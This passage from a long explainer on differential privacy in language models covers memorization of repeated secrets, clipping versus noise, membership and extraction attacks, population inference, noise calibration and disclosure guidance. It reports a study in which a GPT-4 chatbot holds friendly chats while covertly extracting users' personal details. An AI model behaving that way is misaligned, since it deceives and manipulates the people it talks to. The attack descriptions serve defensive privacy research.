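Developers often use large batches, many steps and high learning rates because these improve a private model's accuracy at a fixed epsilon. The researchers found that all three also increased leakage. A developer who has to keep the total amount of training the same can reduce leakage by using larger batches and fewer steps. Another option is to lower the learning rate and train for longer. These rules were much better than chance at predicting which of two models would leak less, including at epsilons that the researchers had not used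 to develop them.

An ordinary audit would not have identified the leakiest models. When Hu and colleagues audited their models with planted canaries, the audited epsilons had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the leakage of real secrets. A regulator who finds little leakage from one model at ε = 8 therefore can't assume that other models with the same or a lower epsilon are equally safe.

The sizes of the leaks are harder to generalize than the differences between models. Of 200 authors, the researchers kept only the 52 whose genres were memorized by each of three models trained without privacy. A similar check on Enron email left 13 of 69 secrets. Each appeared in 24 to 925 emails, and several were signature blocks with phone numbers. These secrets are more like the phone number in Alice's fifty signatures than a fact she mentioned once.

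### Clipping compared with noise

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, published in November 2026, Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset of 75,000 other examples. Each value appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters, gave each model the text that came before a planted value, and checked whether the model's continuation contained the value.

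They trained every model in three ways: normally, with clipped gradients but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The second method shows how much of DP-SGD's protection comes from clipping. The table shows the share of planted values the attack recovered from the models trained without noise.

| Model | 10 copies, normal training | 10 copies, clipping only | 50 copies, normal training | 50 copies, clipping only |
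|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 0.3% | 62% | 83% |
| VaultGemma | 0% | 0% | 46% | 45% |

With DP-SGD, the attack recovered nothing from any model at any number of copies.

Clipping helped some models at ten copies but gave no reliable protection at fifty, and Gemma-3-1B leaked more with clipping than without it. Clipping limits how much one copy can change the model in a single step, but fifty copies can still change it in the same direction many times. Clipping alone adds no noise to hide their combined effect, so it has no finite epsilon.

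VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect the data later used to fine-tune it. When the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy, attacks recovered almost half of the values that appeared fifty times in that data.

The researchers had used different values for each number of copies, so they checked whether the values themselves could explain why recovery rose with repetition. They planted the same 50 values in Gemma-2-2B's training data at several frequencies. Without differential privacy, the attack recovered none of the values at one copy, 36 percent at five and 90 percent at ten, so repetition itself caused most of the increase.

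### What zero successes can show

All 9,600 attacks on the DP-SGD models failed, across the four models and three training runs of each. The evidence is weaker than that total suggests for a frequently repeated secret like Alice's phone number, because only 80 of the 800 values appeared fifty times, which gives 240 attempts per model.

Zero successes in 240 independent attempts would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the true success rate is below about 1.2 percent. The attempts were not fully independent, because the researchers used the same 80 values in all three repetitions. If the repetitions added no information, the upper limit would be about 3.7 percent.

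Part of the protection may also have come from the models learning less overall, since a model that has barely learned its task has probably not memorized many phone numbers either. At ε = 5, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 79 to 47 percent. VaultGemma's fell from 54 to 32 percent, about what random guessing among the three answers would achieve.

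In a second set of runs, which provides better evidence, the researchers chose the training settings for each model separately to make it as accurate as possible, and tested ε = 3, 5 and 8. At ε = 8, Gemma-2-2B reached 80 percent on MNLI, compared with 87 percent without privacy, and it found personal details in a text almost as well as the version trained without privacy. Poor learning therefore can't explain why the attack recovered none of the planted values from this model at 1, 10 or 50 copies. Without privacy, the attack recovered 94 percent at ten copies.

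The attacks were fairly simple, however. For each value, the researchers tried the most likely continuation and then ten random ones. Suppose the model would produce a particular phone number once in every 1,000 random continuations. Ten attempts would miss it 99 percent of the time, but an attacker who generated 1,000 continuations would have a 63 percent chance of seeing it. The attacker would still have to recognize it among the wrong numbers, for example by calling them.

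The researchers also didn't test an attacker with a short list of possible numbers. Lukas and colleagues found that an attacker with a short list of candidates succeeded 8.3 percent of the time at ε = 8, while an attacker without a list filled in the right name only 0.55 percent of the time on the same private model.

*VaultGemma* reports a much larger test of pretraining data. Google took about a million samples from the model's training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. Google counted a continuation as memorized if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10 percent. It detected no memorization in VaultGemma but detected some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

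If the samples had been drawn at random from the training data, zero successes in a million would put the memorization rate below about 3 in a million, so up to about 38,000 of the dataset's 12.7 billion sequences could still be memorized. Google instead spread the samples evenly across the dataset's sources, which makes the estimate less certain for any one kind of text.

The theory predicts this result for unpredictable text that occurs once. Suppose a model that had not trained on a sequence would complete it correctly once in a billion attempts. At ε = 2, training on the sequence can raise that rate to at most about 7.5 in a billion, including delta. A test with a million samples would almost certainly find nothing.

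The prediction does not cover repeated text, and Diwan and colleagues got VaultGemma to complete some of it. Their result is compatible with Google's because Google tested the training data broadly, while Diwan and colleagues looked specifically at repeated text.

### Membership attacks with different reference models

In the November 2026 experiments, a membership attack called Window-Based Comparison, which looks for local signs of memorization within a text, had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.98 on models trained without differential privacy. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training, so guessing gives 0.5. On models trained with differential privacy at ε = 3, 5 and 8, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.50.

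In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found much more leakage at ε = 8 with a stronger attacker. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open language model, on six collections of text, treating each 256-token chunk as one record. Their attack compares how well the target model and a reference model predict a text. If the target does unusually well, the text was probably in its training data.

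The choice of reference model made a large difference. The stronger attack used a shadow model as its reference, trained in the same way as the target on a different part of the same collection. At ε = 8, this attack had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.98, depending on the text and the fine-tuning method. An attack that used only the public version of Pythia had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.66.

For Alice, the stronger attacker might be a former colleague who kept thousands of the company's emails and knows how the company trained the model. A stranger could download the public base model but would have no similar emails to train on.

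Marek and colleagues also found that fine-tuning data leaked more when it resembled the pretraining data. At ε = 8, the average AUC with a shadow model was 0.78 for text from the same sources as Pythia's pretraining data and 0.73 for less similar text (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles). Text that Pythia had already seen leaked about as much as new text from the same source, which suggests that similarity mattered more than direct overlap. But the difference varied by training method, and the less similar text leaked more when the researchers trained only the model's last layer.

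LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, often leaked less than full fine-tuning at the same epsilon. On Enron email at ε = 8, an attack using a shadow model had an AUC of 0.73 against LoRA and 0.91 against full fine-tuning.

The shadow-model results need some caution because the AUC was still as high as 0.80 at ε = 0.1, which is more than the guarantee allows. To rank a training record above one left out, an attack has to distinguish a model trained on the first record from one trained on the second. The two training sets differ by the replacement of one record, so the simplest limit is twice the add-or-remove epsilon, or 0.2. The AUC can then average at most e^0.2/(e^0.2 + 1), or about 0.55, plus a small addition for delta.

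An AUC of 0.80 therefore suggests a problem with the attack's setup, the training or the calculation of epsilon. The shadow model itself may have revealed which texts were in the other part of the collection. The AUC at ε = 0.1 was 0.50 to 0.52 when the reference model was the public version of Pythia. This result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

The same problem could have raised the figures at ε = 8, where the theoretical limit is so close to 1 that inflated figures could still fall below it. Marek and colleagues conclude that practical protection requires an epsilon below 0.1. The results with the public reference model support a less strict conclusion, at least for attackers who have no similar data of their own.

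### Why measured leakage usually stays below the limit

The table compares the main experiments. Percentages are shares of the targeted facts that the attack recovered, unless stated otherwise.

| Experiment | Model and text | Record | ε | Attack | Result without privacy | Result with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, court cases | Sentence | 8 | Generate text without a prompt | 23% | 3.0% |
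| Lukas and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, court cases | Sentence | 8 | Choose from 100 names | 70% | 8.3% |
| Szep and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, hospital records | Training example | 2 to 8 | Complete a name, counting any name in the data | 11,754 matches | Over 60% fewer |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7b, paraphrased author biographies | Question and answer | 8 | Ask for the genre ten times | 100%, by selection | From little to over 80% |
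| *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B, contact details with 10 copies | Training example | 5 | Complete the text | 88% | 0% |
| *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B, contact details with 50 copies | Training example | 5 | Complete the text | 100% | 0% |
| *VaultGemma* | VaultGemma, pretraining data | 1,024 tokens | 2 | Complete 50 tokens | Some, in other Gemma models | None detected |
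| Marek and colleagues | Pythia 1B, Enron email | 256 tokens | 8 | Membership, with a shadow model | AUC 1.00 | AUC 0.57 to 0.91 |
| Marek and colleagues | Pythia 1B, Enron email | 256 tokens | 8 | Membership, with the public base model | AUC 0.98 to 1.00 | AUC 0.54 to 0.59 |

The attackers in these experiments were much weaker than the informed attacker that the limits assume. They had only the finished model, and most could only send it prompts.

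The limits must also hold for the most revealing record and training settings. Most names and phone numbers are not worst cases, and an average over hundreds of them can be low even if a few are exposed. Extraction is also harder than membership inference, because the model has to produce every digit correctly.

The gap between the limit and the attack's result can be large. For the contact details with fifty copies, the simple group limit was 5 × 50 = 250, which allows recovery with certainty, but the attack recovered nothing.

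The gap is smaller when the attacker has only a few possibilities. When the attacker must choose among 100 names, a Gaussian curve with μ = 1.67 would limit the success rate to about 26 percent if the name occurred in a single sentence. The attack reached 8.3 percent, about a third of that, using only queries to the finished model.

Training settings can also reduce the gap. The genres that leaked from Llama-2-7b occurred in about 15 records each, fewer than the fifty copies of the contact details that did not leak. One likely reason the genres leaked anyway is that a genre is much easier to guess than an email address or phone number. Another is that the model was trained on the genres with a learning rate at least 50 times higher than the one used in the direct comparison of clipping and noise.

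In the experiments closest to Alice's case, run at ε = 8, Lukas and colleagues recovered no phone numbers from models trained on Enron email, and Gemma-2-2B reproduced none that had appeared fifty times in its training data. But we can infer little about her risk from these results if her employer uses a much higher learning rate or an attacker already knows all but two digits of her number. Once the company has published the model's parameters, anyone can attack them again with better methods, so the measured leakage can rise while the theoretical limit stays the same.

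## Separate what the record reveals from what the population reveals

Some guesses about Alice would be correct even if her employer had never trained a model on her emails, just as a trial linking smoking to cancer lets people infer the risk to smokers who took no part in it. An attack on a language model may therefore score well without revealing anything about individual training records.

Suppose the company's model learns from the emails of 1,000 night-shift engineers that 900 of them have a sleep disorder. An attacker who knows that Alice works nights guesses that she has it too. The same guess about each of the 1,000 engineers would be right 90 percent of the time. If the company removes Alice's record and retrains, the rate in the data becomes 899 in 999 (89.99 percent) if she has the disorder, or 900 in 999 (90.09 percent) if she doesn't. In either case, the attacker makes the same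 guess and is right just as often.

Slides from the US National Academies describe a similar case, in which Bob has a 90 percent probability of having cancer according to the data. The slides distinguish learning about the population from learning how Bob differs from it. In the engineers' case, the attacker is wrong about the 100 who sleep well. To be right about them, the attacker would need information that sets them apart from their colleagues, and their own emails are an obvious place to look.

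### Measuring what the record adds

Suppose an attacker guesses correctly for 50 percent of the engineers without the model, 90 percent with a model trained without the target's record, and 91 percent with a model trained on that record. The model trained on the record improves the attack by 41 percentage points, but only one of those points comes from the record itself. Epsilon limits only that increase from 90 to 91 percent.

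The earlier limit on attribute inference applies here, with the attacker's success rate without the target's record as the baseline. At δ = 0, including the record can reduce the attacker's error rate by a factor of at most e^ε. If the error rate is 10 percent without the record, the success rate with it is at most 91.0 percent at ε = 0.1, 96.3 percent at ε = 1 and 99.997 percent at ε = 8. A Gaussian trade-off curve with μ = 1.67 lowers the last limit only to 99.8 percent. At ε = 8, the company would therefore need an experiment to show that the record adds only one percentage point.

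The most direct experiment is to train many models with the record and many without it, as in an audit. An experiment that takes less compute is to run the attack on people in the training data and on similar people whom the company left out at random. Inference from population patterns works equally well on both groups, so the difference in the attack's success rate estimates how much including a person's record helps the attack on average.

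That average can hide a few badly exposed people. If training made the attack certain to succeed against one engineer in 100, the overall success rate would rise only from 90 to 90.1 percent. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so the test would probably not detect the increase.

Researchers have not always made this comparison. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, examined prominent attacks on strongly anonymized data and found several problems that exaggerated the risk. One was that some papers lacked a correct baseline for statistical inference.

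### Attribute inference compared with imputation

In statistics, imputation means filling in missing values from patterns in other records. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether attribute inference attacks do anything more. They trained small neural networks on 50,000 records from either Texas hospitals or US census surveys. An attacker who knew all of a person's other attributes then tried to infer a missing one, such as ethnicity.

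Earlier attacks, which used only a model's answers, performed poorly. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as three of the attacks. A fourth attack did better, but it included imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

Jayaraman and Evans then built an attack that finds the ten neurons inside the model whose activity best indicates the sensitive value and combines their output with imputation. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses that a hospital patient was Hispanic were correct. A random guess would be right 28 percent of the time.

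| Method (Jayaraman and Evans) | Attacker has 5,000 similar records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internal activity | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Same attack on a model trained at ε = 1 | 62% | 57% | 52% |

An attacker with only 50 similar records gained a lot from the model, while one with 5,000 gained almost nothing, because those 5,000 records already showed how ethnicity relates to the other attributes. Training at ε = 1 did not remove the gain for the attacker with 50 records, although it lowered the model's accuracy at its own task, predicting a patient's surgical procedure, from 46 to 30 percent.

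The guarantee allows this because the attack worked about as well on patients outside the training data. Using only the private model's internal activity, the attacker was right 49 percent of the time about patients in the training data and 48 percent about others. Yet for an attacker with 50 records, the same method was 22 percentage points more accurate than imputation. That attacker had learned about Texas patients in general from the model.

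The gap was wider when the researchers multiplied the internal signal by the imputation score. The attack was then right 62 percent of the time for patients in the training data and 55 percent for others. On the census data, it was two points more accurate for people outside the training data. These results are consistent with the training records having a small effect on average, but they don't rule out an effect for individual records.

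In another experiment, the researchers found an average of 39 Hispanic patients per model whom the new attack flagged strongly but imputation would have missed. They removed those patients from the training data and retrained. The attack still flagged about 23 of them, so removing their own records had not protected most of these patients. It also flagged about 11 patients who had not been at risk before. Some of these changes may have come from retraining itself, which produces a slightly different model each time.

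### Whether population inference breaches privacy

Many researchers who developed differential privacy do not consider population inference a privacy breach. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) defended this view in a dispute over the 2020 US Census. Another group had used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with the Census Bureau's differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and the group concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

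Bun and colleagues replied that this was how the method should work. The predictor had learned how surnames and neighbourhoods relate to ethnicity. If a voter moves or changes her name, its prediction can change even though her ethnicity has not. They compared this relationship to the link between smoking and cancer, which scientists established without the records of some of today's smokers, who had not yet been born.

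Equal accuracy also didn't show that the two releases were equally private. According to Bun and colleagues, the 2010 protection was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. Both releases preserve the general pattern, so a test of population inference can't detect the difference in privacy.

A stricter definition would rule out useful research. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. A study that establishes the link between smoking and cancer fails this test because it reveals that anyone known to smoke has a higher risk of cancer, including people who refused to take part.

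Jayaraman and Evans counter that a person harmed by an inference is harmed whether it came from her own record or from other people's. Releasing the model adds little risk if the pattern is already public. But if only the company knows how common sleep disorders are among its night-shift engineers, the model gives outsiders a new way to make guesses about Alice. She can't prevent this by withholding her emails, so Jayaraman and Evans argue that protection has to come from restricting access to the model or limiting what it reveals about the population.

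This is a good reason not to release a model just because its epsilon is small. However, it doesn't show that training broke its privacy guarantee. Adding enough noise to hide the pattern would also hide it from a doctor studying the effects of night work. The company has to decide separately whether outsiders should learn the pattern.

The model can also reveal more about a pattern when more people share it. If the pattern concerns only Alice's team of five, the simple group limit at ε = 0.1 per person is 0.5, so the noise hides much of the pattern. For 1,000 engineers, the limit is 100, which allows the model to reveal the pattern almost exactly. At ε = 8 per person, even the team's limit is 40.

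### When records are related

In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that when people's records are related, differential privacy can protect them less than it seems to. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) discusses an example inspired by Kifer and Machanavajjhala's work. Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease, and each person's record reveals something about the other.

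Suppose Byron has the disease exactly when Ada does, and an attacker considers the two possibilities equally likely. The survey has ε = 0.5 under the replace-one relation. If only Byron takes part, the attacker can guess Ada's status correctly at most 62 percent of the time. If both take part, the simple limit for two records is ε = 1, and this maximum rises to 73 percent. Refusing to take part would therefore reduce Ada's risk but not remove it.

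Tschantz and colleagues reply that the guarantee concerns the data Ada submits, not her genes. If she changed her answer on the form, Byron's answer would stay the same, and the probability of any result would change by a factor of at most e^0.5. If her genes had been different, Byron's might have been too, in which case both answers would have changed. The guarantee limits the effect of one answer, no matter how closely the answers are related. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, describes this as the difference between secrets from you and secrets about you.

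The limit for an informed attacker doesn't cover everything that other attackers can learn from related records, as with Bob's reply that quotes Alice's phone number. An attacker who already has Byron's record knows Ada's status before seeing the survey, but one who has neither record can learn about her status from both.

Exact statistics published elsewhere can also link records. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) gives the example of a table with counts of 2 and 2 in the first row and 2 and 8 in the second. The publisher adds independent Laplace noise to each count, but the exact row and column totals, 4 and 10 in both cases, are already public.

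An attacker can now estimate the 8 in four ways. The first is to read its noisy count directly. The second and third are to subtract either neighbouring cell's noisy count from a total of 10. The fourth is to add 6 to the noisy count in the opposite corner, because the totals fix the difference between those two cells. Averaging the four estimates halves the standard deviation of the noise, from 1.4 to 0.7 at ε = 1.

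If a table has 100 cells and enough exact totals that any one cell determines all the others, the attacker has 100 estimates of each count. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.14, so the rounded average is almost always the true count.

The guarantee for the noisy counts still compares tables that differ in one record, but no table that differs from the real one by a single record fits the public totals. In the small example, raising one count by 1 means lowering two others and raising the fourth. The nearest possible table therefore differs by four records, and the simple limit is 4ε. The exact totals have no finite epsilon, so the full release, which includes them, has none either. But Machanavajjhala notes that laws or contracts sometimes require publishers to release exact totals.

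A friendship on a social network presents a different problem because it can lead to many others. Noise that hides one link between Alice and Bob may not hide the hundreds of links that later formed between their groups of friends. An attacker who knows how such networks grow could infer the first friendship from the total number of links. Removing the record of that friendship would leave the later links in place, just as deleting Alice's email leaves the replies.

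Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proved that no useful algorithm can protect every secret under every possible relation between records. Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count that reliably distinguishes 1,000 cancer patients from 2,000. If an attacker knows that the higher number occurs exactly when Bob has a certain disease, the count reveals Bob's diagnosis. This relation is contrived, but the theorem guarantees that one like it exists for any release that can distinguish between datasets.

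Differential privacy does not protect against some inferences, but a definition that covered them all would make the data useless. It would require nearly the same output whether all 1,000 night-shift engineers had a sleep disorder or none did. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise on the count would then need a standard deviation of about 1,400 instead of 1.4.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's alternative, called Pufferfish, asks the data's owner to specify which relations to protect against. The owner lists pairs of mutually exclusive secrets, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has diabetes", and a set of probability distributions θ that attackers might believe describe the data. For every listed pair s and s′, every θ that allows both, and every output w, the algorithm M must satisfy

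Pr[M(data) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) = w | s′, θ].

The output can then change the attacker's odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the secrets are suitably chosen and θ includes every distribution where people's records are independent. A hospital could add distributions in which relatives share a disease. But for a company's email, nobody could list all the ways one person's messages relate to another's.

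### Inference from text in the prompt

An attacker can also give a language model text that Alice wrote and ask what it reveals about her. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave nine language models the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as each writer's location, age and income. In one illustrative example, a commuter complains about waiting for a hook turn, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this driving manoeuvre is common.

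GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the attributes. It reached 86 percent for location, 78 percent for age and 62.5 percent for income, which had only 40 labels. The researchers checked for memorized comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses, so recall of the training data can't explain these results.

These rates don't apply to everyone who posts online. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they labelled the profiles by reading them. They had reasonably certain labels for only 1,066 of the 4,160 combinations of profile and attribute. So the scores measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when the text contained clues. GPT-4 could also have got some answers right by guessing common values, especially for sex, where its accuracy was 97.8 percent.

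Removing explicit details from the text helped only partly. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete names, places, dates, ages and other numbers, but GPT-4 still identified 55 percent of the locations. Its accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69 to 62 percent on the hardest, because the clues to those were regional expressions and other context that the tool didn't remove.

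These were 2023 models, and larger ones did better. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 51 percent with 7 billion parameters to 66 percent with 70 billion, so more capable models may infer more from the same posts.

The attacker can also try to learn about Alice by talking to her, instead of waiting for her to post something. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues had a GPT-4 chatbot hold friendly conversations while secretly trying to learn where its users lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed about 59 percent of the details correctly. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

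Private training can't prevent any of this, because the text enters the model after training. Let x be Alice's forum posts and g(M(D), x) the model's answer when an attacker puts them in the prompt. For any set S of answers, the guarantee is

Pr[g(M(D), x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′), x) ∈ S] + δ.

Both models receive Alice's posts in the prompt. If the company never trained on her text, the two models are the same and the inequality holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Both could still infer her city correctly 86 percent of the time. A smaller epsilon would bring the two probabilities closer together without making either small.

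Alice could perturb her text before giving it to a chatbot, but the text would need its own privacy guarantee, and this wouldn't protect posts that are already public. A provider could also train its model to refuse such requests. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Google's PaLM 2 models refused most often, at 10.7 percent, and many of those refusals may have been reactions to sensitive topics such as domestic violence.

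The same problem arises if the company connects its model to a program that searches staff email and adds the results to the prompt. A colleague who asks how to reach Alice could get her phone number from one of her messages, even if the model never trained on that message. The ε of 8 doesn't cover this use of her email, so the company also has to control whose messages each person can search.

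## Choose the noise, state the guarantee and count the cost

The noise determines how much protection the training emails get. Developers usually choose a target epsilon, such as 8, and calculate the noise level σ that achieves it. The company could instead start with an attack it wants to prevent, set the highest level of attack success it would accept, and calculate the noise needed to stay below that level.

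### Work backwards from a named risk

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and each employee who has it has mentioned it in one email. The company can find the noise in five steps:

1. Choose the attack. Someone uses the model to flag employees who seem to have the disease.
2. Set the baseline. A cautious attacker wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. If the model revealed nothing about the emails, this attacker would also flag one in 1,000 of the people with the disease.
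3. Set the acceptable success rate. The company decides that the attacker may flag at most one in 100 of the people with the disease.
4. Find μ. A formula from Kulynych and Honkela gives μ = Φ⁻¹(0.01) − Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −2.33 + 3.09 = 0.76.
5. Find σ. Replacing an email that mentions the disease with one that doesn't can move the sum of the gradients by up to 2C, so μ is about 2q√T/σ. With q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, σ has to be about 2.6. A privacy accountant can then check the exact value.

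Among 100,000 employees, the attacker would flag about one of the 100 who have the disease, along with about 100 who don't. A flagged person's chance of having it would rise from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent.

The company should not use the attacker's overall accuracy as the success rate here. As with the rarer disease in the census example, an attacker who always answers "no" is right almost every time, so overall accuracy would barely reflect the harm to people who are ill.

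A developer who reasoned from epsilon alone would set e^ε = 10, which gives ε = 2.3. With δ = 0.00001, that requires a σ of about 3.5. Starting from the risk instead gives σ = 2.6, about a quarter less noise, but it protects less against more cautious attackers. An attacker who wrongly flags only one healthy person in 100,000 could flag people with the disease up to 23 times as often at σ = 2.6, compared with 11 times at σ = 3.5.

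The calculation also covers only one email per person. If someone mentioned the disease in three emails, μ for the three together would be three times as large, and σ would have to rise to about 7.9.

Kulynych and colleagues found a similar benefit when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to rise by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline chance. They needed about 20 percent less noise to meet this limit when they calculated it from the full trade-off curve instead of with Rényi accounting. The more precise calculation raised accuracy from 52 percent, little better than guessing, to 70 percent under the same limit on the attack.

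### Noise that protects a secret may not hide membership

Noise chosen only to prevent reconstruction can still let an attacker infer whether a record was in the training data. The table uses conversions by Gomez and colleagues and by Kulynych and Honkela. Membership advantage is the attacker's true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

| μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Highest chance of guessing four random digits | Largest membership advantage |
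|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.06% | 20 points |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.33% | 38 points |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 1.3% | 55 points |
| 2.0 | 10 | 4.3% | 68 points |

A company that would accept a 5 percent chance of someone guessing a PIN could choose μ = 2. But if a record was equally likely to be in or out of the data, an attacker could tell whether it was included up to 84 percent of the time. If the emails came from a harassment inquiry, revealing that a record was included could by itself do serious harm. To limit the attacker's accuracy to 60 percent, the company would need a μ of about 0.5, which means adding about four times as much noise.

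The company should calculate σ for each attack that could hurt someone and use the largest value. In the rare-disease example, the σ of 2.6 already limits a fifty-fifty membership guess to about 58 percent, so the company would not need to add more noise to hide membership.

### What to publish

If the company publishes only "ε = 8", nobody outside it can repeat these calculations. The table lists what Alice would need, with the details that *VaultGemma* gives for Google's model.

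| Detail | Why it matters | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One email or everything Alice wrote | A sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Neighbour relation | Can change the meaning of ε by a factor of two | Zeroing-out |
| Delta, with μ or the full trade-off curve | Needed to calculate limits for particular attacks | δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, without μ or a curve |
| Sampling method | Shuffling can make the stated ε too low | Random sampling, with batches padded or cut to a fixed size |
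| Noise, batch size and steps | Let others check the calculation | σ = 0.614, about 518,000 sequences per batch, 100,000 steps |
| Stages covered | Other stages may use the same data without protection | Pretraining, but not the tokenizer |
| Audit results | Can reveal errors in the training or the accounting | A memorization test, which detected nothing |

The company should also state whether its epsilon accounts for the trial runs it used to choose its settings. Audit results are useful even when the company reports all the other details, because models with the same epsilon can leak different amounts.

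Gomez and colleagues want a published guarantee to meet three requirements. It should consist of one or two numbers, a smaller number should always mean more privacy, and the numbers should describe the algorithm accurately. A single epsilon and delta meet only the first. The full curve is accurate but hard to summarize, and two curves can cross. μ meets all three requirements for most DP-SGD runs.

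Developers can check whether μ is accurate enough by measuring the gap between its curve and the exact one. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating μ as a complete description if this gap is below 0.01. For the image classifier with μ = 1.57, the gap was 0.001, compared with 0.217 for the curve based on its epsilon and delta alone. If the gap is too large, they recommend publishing the full curve or another tight guarantee, along with the usual epsilon and delta.

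### Official guidance sets no threshold for epsilon

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST (Near and Darais, 2023), says that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. It is less certain about values from 1 to 20, which many organizations use, and calls the choice of epsilon an open question. It describes the choice of record as more important than epsilon in many ways, and advises organizations to start by considering all of one person's data as the record. It also asks them to report all of the original privacy parameters, so that others can recalculate epsilon at a different delta.

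The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), replaced the draft in March 2025. NIST's announcement gives no limit on epsilon. Co-author Gary Howarth said there is "no simple answer" for balancing privacy with usefulness, and that organizations have to decide each time they use differential privacy.

In Europe, data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to show that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, authorities should decide this case by case. The chance of extracting people's data from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion sets no epsilon that would qualify. A small epsilon could support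 a developer's case, but the developer would still have to account for copies of the same information and for how easily an attacker could guess it.

### VaultGemma's benchmark scores

A small epsilon makes the model less capable. *VaultGemma* compares Google's private model with two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size, and the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

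| Test (percent correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |

Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The drop in performance was largest on TriviaQA, which requires recalling a specific fact, and smallest on SIQA.

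Noise may not explain the whole difference, because Google trained VaultGemma with the data and methods it had used for Gemma 2, an older generation. Comparing VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model would be fairer in this respect.

### Factual errors in private models

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues made that comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and also tested private fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that were too new to be in GPT-J's original training data.

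They then gave each model the title of an article and had it write the text. Another language model split the result into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the article supported.

| Model (Ramesh and colleagues) | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
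| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma, ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7% | 39.1% |

Fine-tuning without privacy modestly improved GPT-J's knowledge of the AI topics, but at ε = 8 that gain disappeared. VaultGemma made more errors than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, although GPT-2 XL predates these articles.

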